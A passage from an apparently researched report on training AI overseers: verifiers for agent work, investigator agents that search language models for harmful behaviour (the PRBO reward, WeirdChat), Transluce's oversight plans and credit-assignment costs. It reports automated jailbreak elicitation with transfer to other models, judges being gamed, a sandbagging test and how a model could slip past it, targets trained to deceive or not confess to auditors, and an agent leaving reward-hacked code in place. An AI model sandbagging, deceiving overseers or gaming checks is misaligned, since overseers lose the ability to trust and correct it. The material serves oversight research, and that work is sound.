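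If SAURON runs out of budget, it marks any undecided criterion as unmet. Unless the penalty λ is large, ARBITER's reward favours acceptance when a search fails. SAURON's rule is safer where a false acceptance is worse than a false rejection, but as a training reward it would penalize good work whenever the judge ran out of budget.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the parts of a judgement further. It gives language models six roles, such as listing the required checks, running them and reviewing the results. An ordinary program then works out the verdict by fixed rules. The model that lists the requirements sees the task but not the agent's work, so the agent can't persuade it to accept an easier goal. The system can't give its highest verdict if a necessary check is impossible to run, and it needs conclusive evidence to reject the work.

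The system had to pick a successful run from five attempts at each of 89 computer tasks. It did so on 80 tasks, compared with 74 for a judge that used the same model to score written records of the runs. The choice could affect the result on only the 36 tasks that had both successful and failed attempts. On those, the system picked a successful run 30 times and the judge 24 times. The scoring rule may have helped the system, because a task counted as a success if any of the runs tied for first place had passed. A system that sorts runs into a few verdicts can produce more ties than one that gives finer scores.

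In two of the six misses, the system approved failed runs because it had checked the agent's answer against files the agent itself had produced. This problem would also affect a trained overseer. Using a stronger model as the judge corrected some other errors but not this kind.

The verifier also helped agents that received its findings while they worked. With it, the same agent solved 11 of 12 mathematics problems instead of 8, 73 of 87 computer tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks instead of 37. Overall, the agent solved 30 tasks only with the verifier and 9 only without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the agent with the verifier had far more computation, and its runs took about ten times as long, so some of the gain may come from that.

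In one case, the system found a fault in a program that the benchmark had passed. The program had to find the largest eigenvalue of a matrix and a matching eigenvector quickly. After trying 4,083 matrices, the verifier found one with entries of very different magnitudes for which the program's answer failed the task's own test. Anyone can confirm the fault by running the program on that matrix, without trusting the judge. The benchmark had checked correctness on only one matrix of each size. Sun and colleagues call the program an example of reward hacking. The agent that wrote it had seen a similar failure in its own tests and left the faulty code in place, but the evidence doesn't show that it meant to deceive the benchmark.

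## Investigators that search a language model for harmful behaviour

ARBITER searches for an input that breaks a program. Similarly, an investigator is an overseer that writes prompts until one leads a language model to behave harmfully, for example by encouraging a user to self-harm. Nobody has a full list of a model's harmful behaviours or of the prompts that trigger them, so the trainer has no ground truth to start from.

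Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the non-profit research lab Transluce, argues that an investigator can learn anyway, because such behaviour is hard to find but comparatively easy to confirm. For example, it may take a long search to catch a coding assistant inserting malware into a user's program, but checking the case is then simple. Each confirmed find can therefore earn a reward, although, as with ARBITER, an unsuccessful search does little to show that the behaviour is absent. Steinhardt expects this to produce specialized overseers that outperform general models many times their size. Transluce has one example from a related task, in which a model fine-tuned from an 8-billion-parameter Llama was better than GPT-4 at explaining what makes individual neurons fire.

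### Learning to write the prompt

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained investigators to write a single prompt that would elicit a chosen behaviour from a target model, usually Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. In the simplest version, the target had to produce an exact text *y*. If π is the investigator and *p* is the target, the objective averages

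$$\log p(y\mid x)-\beta_1\log\pi(x\mid y)+\beta_2\log p(x)$$

over the investigator's prompts *x*. The first term is higher when the prompt makes the text more likely. The second rewards the investigator for spreading its attempts over many different prompts, and the third rewards fluent prompts, because some automated attacks produce gibberish that is easy to detect.

The researchers first collected the target's replies to ordinary prompts and trained the investigator to predict each prompt from its reply. They then had the investigator write several prompts for each text they wanted the target to produce, and used Direct Preference Optimization to train it to prefer prompts that made the text more likely. The investigator often settled on telling the target to repeat the text. To find other strategies, the researchers trained further investigators with a penalty on prompts that the earlier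 ones would have written. One of these learned to open with a list of topics that led naturally into the text.

For behaviours described in words, a judge model decided whether the reply fitted the description. With 25 prompts per behaviour, the success rates were:

| What the target had to do | After learning to predict prompts | After full training |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with a harmful request | 42% | 98% |
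| Support a common misconception | 81.7% | 85.2% |
| Show a trait from a manual of mental disorders | 75.5% | 80.7% |

Reinforcement made a large difference only for harmful requests, which the target had been trained to refuse. For the other two tasks, 25 attempts by the partly trained investigator were nearly as good. Those tasks also used the same model as target and judge, so the judge's verdicts are weaker evidence.

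Some of the attacks also worked on models the investigator had not been trained against. The success rate for harmful requests was 98% on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and up to 28% on GPT-4o. But when Li and colleagues replaced the real conversations in the first stage of training with synthetic ones, the rates fell to 0% on Claude and at most 8% on GPT-4o. The real conversations may have included attacks written by people, so the investigator may have learned some of its transferable strategies from them.

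### A reward for getting closer

Very rare behaviours bring back the problem of tied groups. If a prompt leads to harmful advice once in 10,000 replies, nearly every attempt scores zero. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes Transluce's solution, which is to take replies from a separate proposal model that shows the behaviour more readily and then correct for the difference. Neil Chowdhury and colleagues introduced the resulting reward, the propensity bound or PRBO, in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025). For one prompt *x*, it is

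$$\mathrm{PRBO}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log p(y\mid x)-\log q(y\mid x)+\lambda J(x,y)\big],$$

where *q* is the proposal model, *p* is the target, and *J* is the judge's score from 0 to 1. The last term rewards replies that show the behaviour, and λ sets the size of that reward. The first two terms subtract a penalty for replies that the proposal model writes more readily than the target would. If it is 1,000 times as likely to write a particular reply, the penalty is log 1,000, or about 6.9.

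PRBO is a lower bound because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

$$\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[e^{\lambda J}\big]=\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\Big[\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,e^{\lambda J}\Big]\ \ge\ \mathrm{PRBO}(x).$$

The quantity on the left rises with the target's true rate of the behaviour, so a high PRBO guarantees that the target itself has some tendency to show it.

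Suppose λ is 10 and one prompt triggers the behaviour once in 10,000 replies, while another triggers it once in 1,000. If the proposal model writes only replies that show the behaviour, in the same proportions as the target would, the first prompt scores 10 − 9.21 = 0.79 and the second scores 10 − 6.91 = 3.09, so the investigator can learn that the second is better. With eight ordinary replies to each prompt, both would score zero more than 99% of the time.

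The same penalty discourages replies that the target is unlikely to give. The proposal model could answer a question about the weather with harmful advice and get the highest score from the judge. But the target would almost never write that reply, so log *p* would be very low. To raise the reward, the investigator has to find a prompt that would plausibly lead the target to give the advice itself.

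However, this formula does not penalize a prompt that simply orders the target to misbehave. In the 2025 work, the judge dealt with part of this problem by asking whether the harmful advice was realistic, authentic and unexpected. A newer version, in Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight*, adds a term for the prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim q}\big[\log p_0(x)+\log p(y\mid x)-\log q(x,y)+\lambda J(x,y)\big].$$

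Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the probability that an ordinary language model assigns to the prompt, so unlikely prompts earn less reward. The proposal *q* now covers both prompts and replies, and the −log *q* term rewards variety in them.

Transluce illustrates this with an imagined run in which the target should switch from English to another language without a request to do so. With λ at 5, the invented scores are:

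| Round | Kind of prompt | log *p*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) | log *p*(*y* given *x*) | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for a reply partly in another language | −29.7 | −13.8 | 0.09 |
| 2 | Contains a foreign phrase or idea, with no such request | −12.4 | −5.8 | 0.44 |
| 3 | A wider range, including recipes and words that are hard to translate | −12.8 | −5.2 | 0.66 |

Between the first two rounds, the naturalness of the prompt and reply adds 25.3 to the reward, while the judge's higher score adds only 1.75. The reward can therefore strongly favour natural prompts, but λ also has to suit how rare the behaviour is. If natural prompts trigger a behaviour once in 10,000 replies, the proposal with the highest possible reward would produce it 1.5% of the time with λ at 5 and 99.7% of the time with λ at 15.

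### What the searches have found

Chowdhury and colleagues used PRBO to train investigators against open models, including Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The investigators found previously unknown behaviours, including models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts, according to *3b1b Talent*, a guide to research employers from the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) independently tested PRBO on content that developers train models to refuse. It found that PRBO worked best of three methods when one investigator trained on several behaviours together, but almost always failed when the investigator trained on a single rare behaviour.

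Other searches succeed without training an investigator. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) evolved prompts towards a behaviour, and also generated and tested prompts in large numbers. They found more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six newer open models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for instance, answered an English question about ethics in Russian. Some behaviours appeared in about 1% of replies to a given prompt, and others appeared consistently. *BLOOM-WILT*, which also needs no fine-tuning, revises an auditor's strategy between conversations and changes how the target's replies are sampled. It beat its baseline auditor in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour. Neither result compares these searches with a trained investigator, but both show that there are strong alternatives to training one.

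These findings show that a behaviour can occur, but not how often users will encounter it. Schwettmann says that estimating the frequency requires real user data or realistic simulated users. The findings also become outdated quickly. By August 2026, a Transluce study had found that chatbots were getting better at identifying suicide risk, as Axios' *Study* (2026) reports.

### Training on the results of experiments

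An investigator trained only to elicit behaviours answers one type of question. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* proposes a more general overseer that would learn from the results of many experiments on the same target. Each experiment would be a Python program that changes something about the target and measures the effect.

One example program tests for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse when it detects signs that it is being tested. The program takes a description of a kind of task and has another model write 20 tasks of that kind. It gives each task to the target twice, once labelled as a safety evaluation and once without the label. A judge rates the skill of every reply from 0 to 10, and the program reports whether the average is more than 1.5 points lower with the label.

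Running the program gives a result for each description. Transluce would put each result before its description in the training record. The overseer is trained to predict the next part of the record, so it has to predict which kind of task produced the result. In doing so, it learns to answer "When does this model sandbag?"

Suppose the records contain 800 runs with routine coding tasks, 8 of which showed a large gap, and 200 runs with security tasks, 32 of which did. Security tasks account for 32 of the 40 runs with a large gap, so the overseer should predict a security task with 80% probability when it is given a large gap. That probability depends on the mix of inputs as well as on the target. With 980 coding runs and 20 security runs at the same rates, it would be only about 25%. Transluce acknowledges that an unnatural mix of inputs could lead to poor inferences.

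More generally, the overseer would learn to predict any of a program's outputs from the others. Transluce says that this training data can't be wrong, because each result comes from running the program. The data is correct about what the program measured, but that may not be what the program's author intended to measure. For example, if the judge rates replies inaccurately, the overseer will learn to predict inaccurate ratings.

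Transluce plans to draw the experiments from about 10,000 machine learning papers, around ten from each. That would give about 100,000 programs. Running each one on about 10,000 inputs would produce about a billion records and roughly a trillion tokens. The sandbagging program needs 40 replies from the target per run, so a billion runs of that size would need 40 billion replies.

After this training, the overseer would practise harder searches with a reward that generalizes PRBO, and then learn to turn a person's question into a program. The person could run the program to check the answer. Transluce has set out five stages for testing the idea:

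| Stage | Planned scale | Result that would justify going on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Single tasks | 10,000 records, 1 to 8 billion parameters | Success rises on easy tasks, and PRBO begins to rise on hard ones |
| 2. About 100 tasks together | 100,000 records, 8 to 30 billion parameters | Training on many tasks improves performance on each |
| 3. New tasks without extra training | 1 to 10 million records, 30 to 100 billion parameters | The overseer beats several baselines, then the stage 1 results |
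| 4. Reinforcement learning on elicitation | Not specified | It approaches evolutionary search that uses the same computation |
| 5. Reinforcement learning on varied tasks | Not specified | Broad training beats training on one type of task |

This five-stage programme is still a plan. The trained investigators, PRBO and the *WeirdChat* searches exist, but the general overseer does not appear to. Steinhardt presented the same programme in a talk on 1 September (*Oversight Foundation Models*, 2026). As of early December 2026, Transluce does not seem to have published results from any of the five stages.

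### Predicting what an inspection would show

The plan could also help an overseer choose inspections, although this is an inference from the mathematics and Transluce does not claim it. The value of information depends on how likely each result is and on what the overseer would believe after seeing it. Training on recorded experiments would teach the overseer to predict both. In the sandbagging example, the overseer would learn to expect a large gap in 16% of experiments with security tasks and 1% of those with coding tasks.

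BED-LLM and AR-BED get such predictions from a language model's general knowledge, whereas Transluce's overseer would learn them from experiments on the target. The overseer would still need to know the losses from a wrong verdict, and its probabilities would have to be well calibrated. Its knowledge would also be specific to one target, so developers might have to repeat many of the experiments for each new model.

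### Finds that mislead the judge

An investigator can earn rewards by exploiting errors in the judge. Li and colleagues initially rewarded their investigator when the target began its reply as if it would comply with a harmful request, then added a judge to check that the rest of the reply was harmful. In their work on *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury and colleagues report that automated searches often exploit gaps in the judge. For example, an early judge for self-harm counted advice to apply ice to the skin as harmful. They had people label the transcripts that the search found, then revised the judge's instructions until its verdicts consistently matched the labels.

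The 2026 proposal would use a judge that takes little compute during the search and a stronger one for the final answer. This makes one judge's quirks harder to exploit, but does not help if both judges make the same mistakes. When a reader raised a similar concern about the neuron explanations, Steinhardt replied that the score depends on how well an explanation predicts the neuron's real activity. A language model makes those predictions from the explanation, so Steinhardt conceded that some gaming was probably happening, but said that explanations with higher scores still did better in spot checks by hand.

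Another reader asked about behaviour that is hard to confirm even after an overseer finds it, such as cheating that fools expert programmers or sandbagging on safety research. Steinhardt hopes to break such properties into simpler ones that can each be checked. The sandbagging program does this by using the difference between two scores to detect deliberate underperformance. But it could miss a model that suspects it is being tested whether or not the label is present, because both scores would then be low.

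The target may also adapt to the overseer, as taxpayers do to audits. The same reader pointed out that a target trained against an overseer's verdicts could learn to deceive it, even if the overseer were superhuman at grading. Using the overseer only for audits would give the target less to learn from but make the overseer less useful. There is already evidence that training can make a model harder to investigate. In *AuditBench* (2026), an investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 had more difficulty auditing models trained not to confess their hidden behaviours.

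Steinhardt answers that a sufficiently powerful overseer should catch a deceptive target, and that overseers can be much smaller than the most advanced models, so they are less likely to develop unexpected behaviour of their own. Steinhardt also doubts that rewarding and penalizing behaviour is the best long-term way to align models, and suggests using overseers to trace bad behaviour to the training data that caused it. Developers could then correct the data without training the target against the overseer's verdicts. None of the planned stages tests an overseer against a target that is learning to evade it.

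## How the rewards compare, and what they cost as tasks grow

The cases above use seven main kinds of reward, which developers can combine, as IGPO does. They can add a penalty on inspections to any other reward. In the table, *T* is the number of inspections in an episode, *L* the number of hypotheses, *Y* the number of possible answers to a question, and *k* the number of continuations from each turn.

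| Reward | Ground truth it needs | Extra computation in training | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | The correct verdict | None | Every inspection in an episode gets the same credit |
| Outcome minus a price | The correct verdict and a price for each inspection | Almost none | A badly set price makes the overseer stop too early or too late |
| Change in probability of the answer | The correct verdict | About one scoring pass per turn | A sensible inspection loses reward when its result is misleading |
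| Expected information gain | No verdict, but a list of hypotheses and the likely answers under each | Up to *L* × *Y* likelihoods per question | The overseer ignores faults missing from the list |
| Branching | The correct verdict and a way to return to earlier states | About *k* × *T* continuations per episode | A few continuations give noisy credit |
| Learned critic | The correct verdict | Training and running a second network | The critic predicts badly, especially early in training |
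| Checkable evidence | The correct verdict and a way to test the evidence | One check per episode | The overseer neglects faults that it can't demonstrate |

### The arithmetic for 10 and 100 inspections

The figures below assume 200 hypotheses and three possible answers, as in AR-BED, and four continuations from each turn.

| Extra work per episode | Formula | *T* = 10 | *T* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
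| Outcome reward, with or without a price | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks of submitted evidence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scoring passes for the change in probability | *T* | 10 | 100 |
| Predictions by a critic | *T* | 10 | 100 |
| Likelihoods for expected information gain | *TLY* | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| Continuations for branching | *kT* | 40 | 400 |
| Inspections inside those continuations | *kT*(*T* + 1)/2 | 220 | 20,200 |

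These units take different amounts of compute. Chen and colleagues note that a scoring pass needs to cover only the correct answer. A simple program, however, would reread the whole episode for each measurement. Wang and colleagues avoid this in IGPO by adding *T* copies of the correct answer to the end of the finished episode and restricting each copy's attention to the turns up to the corresponding turn. One pass then measures the belief at every turn. They estimate that this is about *T*/3 times as fast, or roughly 3 times as fast for 10 inspections and 33 times for 100.

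Caching can greatly reduce the computation needed to find expected information gain in Twenty Questions, because the answer to "Is a horse a mammal?" is the same in every game. Caching helps less in code review, since each change brings new files. Opening a file also has far more than three possible results, so developers would have to sort them into a few classes before calculating the expected gain.

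The number of extra inspections grows fastest with branching, because longer episodes have more turns to branch from and each continuation is longer. With ten times as many inspections per episode, branching needs about 92 times as many extra inspections. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) reports that running eight short continuations per episode added about 383,000 turns to the original 153,000. Training took only about 25% longer, because the continuations ran in large parallel batches and needed no gradient calculation. These time savings would be smaller for an overseer that has to run a slow test suite in every continuation.

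A critic needs little computation to make predictions, but training it takes more. *DeltaTTG* (2026) describes a separate model that measures an agent's progress. Training this model took 10.45 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), and the researchers could reuse it to train several agents. On household tasks in familiar rooms, agents succeeded 91.7% of the time with the trained progress model and 81.4% with an untrained one. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that replaces tied groups with new attempts, needed 2.7 times as much computation as GRPO. *DeltaTTG* matched DAPO's success rate with roughly the same computation as GRPO, not counting the progress model's training.

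Running a scorer can take much longer than training it. In a comparison in *TAMTRL* (2026), a process reward model took 2.05 hours to train, but reinforcement learning with it took 38.66 hours. It was the slowest method tested, even though the policy had only 0.6 billion parameters.

### Why long episodes hide the effect of one inspection

Outcome reward adds no computation to an episode, but it may require many more episodes. To see why, suppose an overseer makes *T* inspections, each equally likely to be well or badly chosen, independently of the others. A good choice adds δ to the episode's score and a bad one subtracts δ.

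To find the effect of the first inspection, the trainer compares episodes in which it was well chosen with those in which it was not. The average scores differ by 2δ. The other *T* − 1 inspections also move each score up or down, with a standard deviation of δ√(*T* − 1). With *N* episodes split evenly between the two groups, the standard error of the difference is

$$2\delta\sqrt{\frac{T-1}{N}}.$$

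The trainer needs *N* = 4(*T* − 1) episodes for the difference to be two standard errors above zero, which is 36 episodes for *T* = 10 inspections and 396 for *T* = 100. Even then, about 5 in 100 inspections with no effect would seem to help or harm by chance.

The numbers grow faster when the score is only pass or fail. Suppose good choices throughout would raise the chance of a correct verdict from 10% to 90%, with each inspection contributing equally. One good choice then adds 0.8/*T*. The standard error of the difference is at most 1/√*N*, so the trainer needs

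$$N=\Big(\frac{2T}{0.8}\Big)^2=6.25\,T^2.$$

This is 625 episodes when each has 10 inspections and 62,500 when each has 100, so the total number of inspections rises from 6,250 to 6.25 million. But if one inspection decides the case by itself, its effect stays large no matter how many others the overseer makes, so far fewer episodes are needed.

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) had already analysed a similar case, in which steps don't affect one another. There, counting rewards from further in the future only adds noise to the credit for each step.

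Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, measured this noise directly. Their noise scale ν is the variance of the estimated training update from one episode, divided by the squared size of the average update. If the estimate is unbiased, a batch of *B* episodes gives an update whose direction has an average cosine with the true direction of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

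A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same. When the batch is as large as the noise scale, the cosine is about 0.71. As episodes grew from 5 actions to 200, a factor of 40, the noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 in a simulated running robot (a factor of 28) and from 13 to 533 in a simpler pendulum task (a factor of 41).

This fits their proof that the noise scale grows at most in proportion to the number of actions when the total reward stays between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that the average update doesn't shrink as episodes get longer. In the pass-or-fail example it does shrink, because each inspection matters less, so the number of episodes grows with *T*².

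Scores for single steps avoid some of this noise but add noise of their own. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, notes that researchers have tested these methods on episodes of 5 to 30 turns, while software agents often take 50 to 100 or more. It warns that estimating credit for every turn could require a lot of computation and become unreliable at that length.

*When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes how this happens in GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state. An action that was tried once and happened to succeed gets too much credit. Shrinkage corrects this by pulling estimates based on few attempts towards the average. Suppose the average success rate from a state is 40% and one action has succeeded in its only attempt. Adding four imaginary attempts at the average rate lowers that action's estimated success rate from 100% to 52%.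 With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, a method based on shrinkage beat GiGPO by 5.2 points on household tasks and 7.3 on a shopping site, with almost no extra computation.

### Outcome reward on long tasks

Outcome reward can still work on long tasks if the trainer runs enough attempts. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps. An episode could last 50 turns, and the model earned a reward only if the final state passed every test. Its success rate on the standard test set rose from 22.8% to 79.5%.

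They had only 90 training tasks but made 32 attempts at each of them in each of 90 rounds. That is 259,200 episodes and up to 13 million turns. They chose large groups to avoid ties, which give GRPO no signal. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *n* has mixed results is

$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n.$$

Longer tasks can make *p* very small. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time, and must get every step right, succeeds on 74% of ten-step tasks but only about 5% of hundred-step tasks. At 5%, a group of eight has mixed results 34% of the time, and a group of 32 has them 81% of the time. When a group of 32 contains a single success, that episode gets an advantage of about +5.6 and each failure gets −0.18, so one lucky episode can dominate the update.

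Using groups of eight instead of 32 lowered the final result by 16.4 points, although that run also had only a quarter as many episodes. Giving partial credit for the share of tests passed lowered the result by 1.8 points. Pu and colleagues conclude that partial credit mainly makes up for too few attempts. Each comparison comes from one training run, so the 1.8-point difference means little. Still, the overall result is good evidence that outcome reward can work with long episodes.

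An overseer that chooses between two verdicts is less likely to have a success rate as low as 5%, because it can guess. The calculation applies more directly when the overseer must produce evidence, such as an input that breaks a program.

Wei and colleagues compared using a learned critic with sampling more attempts, and found that the critic helped most when episodes were scarce. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on command-line tasks that took 26 to 30 turns on average. PPO with a critic and 128 episodes per update did as well as GRPO with 512, and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 episodes per update, the two methods scored within 0.6 points of each other, and GRPO used 18% to 29% less computation. The critic also received the grading tests and the target state as input, so its advantage depended on more ground truth than the final score.

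In the pendulum task, GRPO needed much larger batches to overtake a version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic as episodes grew longer. It needed 4 episodes per update when episodes had 5 actions, 256 when they had 25, and 65,536 when they had 200. The language model experiments don't isolate the effect of length, because the command-line tasks differed from the shorter mathematics tasks in other ways too. Each command-line setting also had only one training run.

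### What multi-turn reinforcement learning improves

A higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent chooses each step better. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared trained and untrained models with different limits on the number of turns. The tasks were FrozenLake, a grid that the agent must cross without falling into a hole, and three others in programming, tool use and database queries. The figures below are for a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. They give the percentage of tasks that it solved at least once in eight attempts:

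| Task (full limit) | Turns allowed | Untrained | Trained with the full limit | Trained with varied limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70) | 25% | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 |
| FrozenLake (70) | 100% | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| Programming (10) | 25% | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 |
| Programming (10) | 100% | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| Tool use (24) | 25% | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| Tool use (24) | 100% | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
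| Database queries (10) | 25% | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 |
| Database queries (10) | 100% | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

With a quarter of the turns, ordinary training did not improve performance on any task. Some FrozenLake and tool-use tasks are impossible in so few turns, but an agent could in principle solve every programming and database task in one turn.

Zhu and colleagues then gave both models the same positions and compared their next actions. The trained model chose better on only 46.8% of programming positions and 42.8% of FrozenLake positions. When the researchers first inserted a mistake, it chose better on 67.3% and 65.7%, respectively. It also succeeded more often from those positions, with rates of 38.5% versus 22.9% in programming and 51.3% versus 38.6% on FrozenLake. Training had mainly improved its ability to recover from errors.

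The programming measure scores each step by how many tests the current program passes, so a failed attempt scores badly even if it reveals the cause of a bug. FrozenLake avoids this problem because the researchers calculated the exact value of each move, assuming the best possible play afterwards. The planted mistakes were artificial, such as random moves away from the goal, and may differ from the errors an agent makes by itself.

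These agents were doing tasks rather than judging them. If overseers learn in the same way, an outcome reward could produce one that starts with a poor inspection and corrects itself later, which would work well with fifty inspections but badly with five. The medical measurement policy JAFA similarly depended on its training budget. An overseer on a live machine may also be unable to undo the effects of a bad first inspection.

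Training on longer runs can encourage unnecessary work. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), a model trained with a horizon of 8K solved a text-editor task in five of eight attempts, averaging 13.0 steps per attempt, while one trained with a horizon of 16K solved it in three of eight, averaging 23.1. On another task, the 16K model often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting problem and broke the script while trying to fix it.

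Zhu and colleagues' remedy, BudgetMix, varies the turn limit during training and leaves the reward unchanged. For each group of attempts, it picks a limit between 10% and 100% of the full number of turns and tells the agent how many remain. Across both model sizes and three training methods, BudgetMix raised success by an average of 7.5 points when the agent had a quarter of the turns and 5.3 points when it had half. With all the turns, it did slightly better than ordinary training. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) similarly argues that the limit should adapt to the agent's ability instead of staying at the maximum.

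Rewards for single steps also helped on FrozenLake, where the researchers could calculate them exactly. They couldn't do this on the tool-use tasks, where GiGPO and PPO did about as well as GRPO. Even when GPT-5.6 Sol scored each action, the rewards weren't consistently useful across tasks. An overseer's inspections are closer to the tool-use case, because nobody can calculate the exact value of opening a file.

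### Labels, training computation and inspections in use

A reward can save labels, training computation or inspections after training, and a saving on one may do nothing for the others.

Most of these rewards need a correct verdict for every training case. Rewarding the change in the answer's probability gives a signal for each turn from that one label, which may reduce the number of episodes needed but not the number of labelled cases. Outcome reward can work with few labels if the trainer runs enough episodes on each case, as it did on AppWorld's 90 tasks. Expected information gain needs no verdicts, but somebody must supply the hypotheses. Checkable evidence often needs more preparation than a label, such as a validator and a correct solution for every programming problem. Developers can reduce the number of labels by choosing which cases an expert judges, as tax authorities do with audits,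 and then use any of the rewards.

Belief scores and critics can save training computation by making each episode more informative. This matters most when episodes take a lot of resources to generate. In Wei and colleagues' command-line experiments, generating episodes took about 80% of GRPO's computation, excluding the cost of the machines the agents worked on.

Penalizing inspections is the most direct way to reduce their number in use. The Judge in *VeriCUA*, which was penalized for calling its Probe, also revisited places less often than a prompted GPT-5.4, with repeat visits making up 13.6% of its Probe's actions, compared with 19.8% for GPT-5.4. AR-BED saves a large amount of computation in use by removing the calculation between questions, but it does not reduce the number of questions.

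Extra inspections in training can be offset by savings later if the trained overseer needs fewer inspections per case. Suppose developers train on 10,000 episodes of ten inspections each, with four continuations from each turn. Branching adds 2.2 million inspections. If the trained overseer then needs eight inspections per case instead of ten, the savings offset the added inspections after 1.1 million cases. That takes 11 days at the 100,000 cases a day that OpenAI's code reviewer handled in 2025. With 100 inspections per episode, branching adds 202 million. If the overseer then saves 20 inspections per case, offsetting them takes 101 days at the same rate, and developers may want to replace the model before then.

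### Hypotheses, replay and evidence

In every case, training has to turn limited ground truth into guidance about what to inspect. The cases differ in what else the trainer has available:

| Case | Who supplies the hypotheses | Can the trainer return to an earlier state? | Can someone check the evidence by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical measurements | The records, as a fixed set of diagnoses | Yes, if the record is complete | No, a measurement usually only shifts the odds |
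| Tax audits | Nobody; a model predicts an amount | Only for returns with an audit result | Yes, an audit finds the amount owed |
| Twenty Questions | Developers or a language model | Yes | No, an answer only narrows the list |
| Search agents, both approaches | Nobody; training scores the known answer | Yes, with a fixed set of documents | Partly, by checking that the documents support the answer |
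| Computer-use judge | The Judge, which writes its own checks | Only by copying the machine | Often, as with a slide that has no notes |
| Code judge | The judge, from its reading of the program | Yes, by restoring the files | Yes for a fault, no for an acceptance |
| Investigators of language models | Developers, who describe the behaviour | Yes, by repeating the conversation | Usually, with a judge model |

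Expected information gain suits cases where the list of hypotheses is reasonably complete, and branching suits cases where the trainer can restore a state with little compute. When neither condition holds, the overseer can still learn from single attempts if the trainer uses a critic or compares results across a batch. Rewarding checkable evidence suits faults that the overseer can demonstrate.

An overseer of ordinary code changes falls between these cases. A trainer can restore the code's files, but perhaps not an outside service that the program uses. Developers can list common faults but not every possible fault, and a failing test can demonstrate some faults but not a confusing design or a missing feature. For faults that are neither listed nor easy to demonstrate, the trainer can learn only from the final verdict, which provides less information about each inspection as reviews get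 longer.
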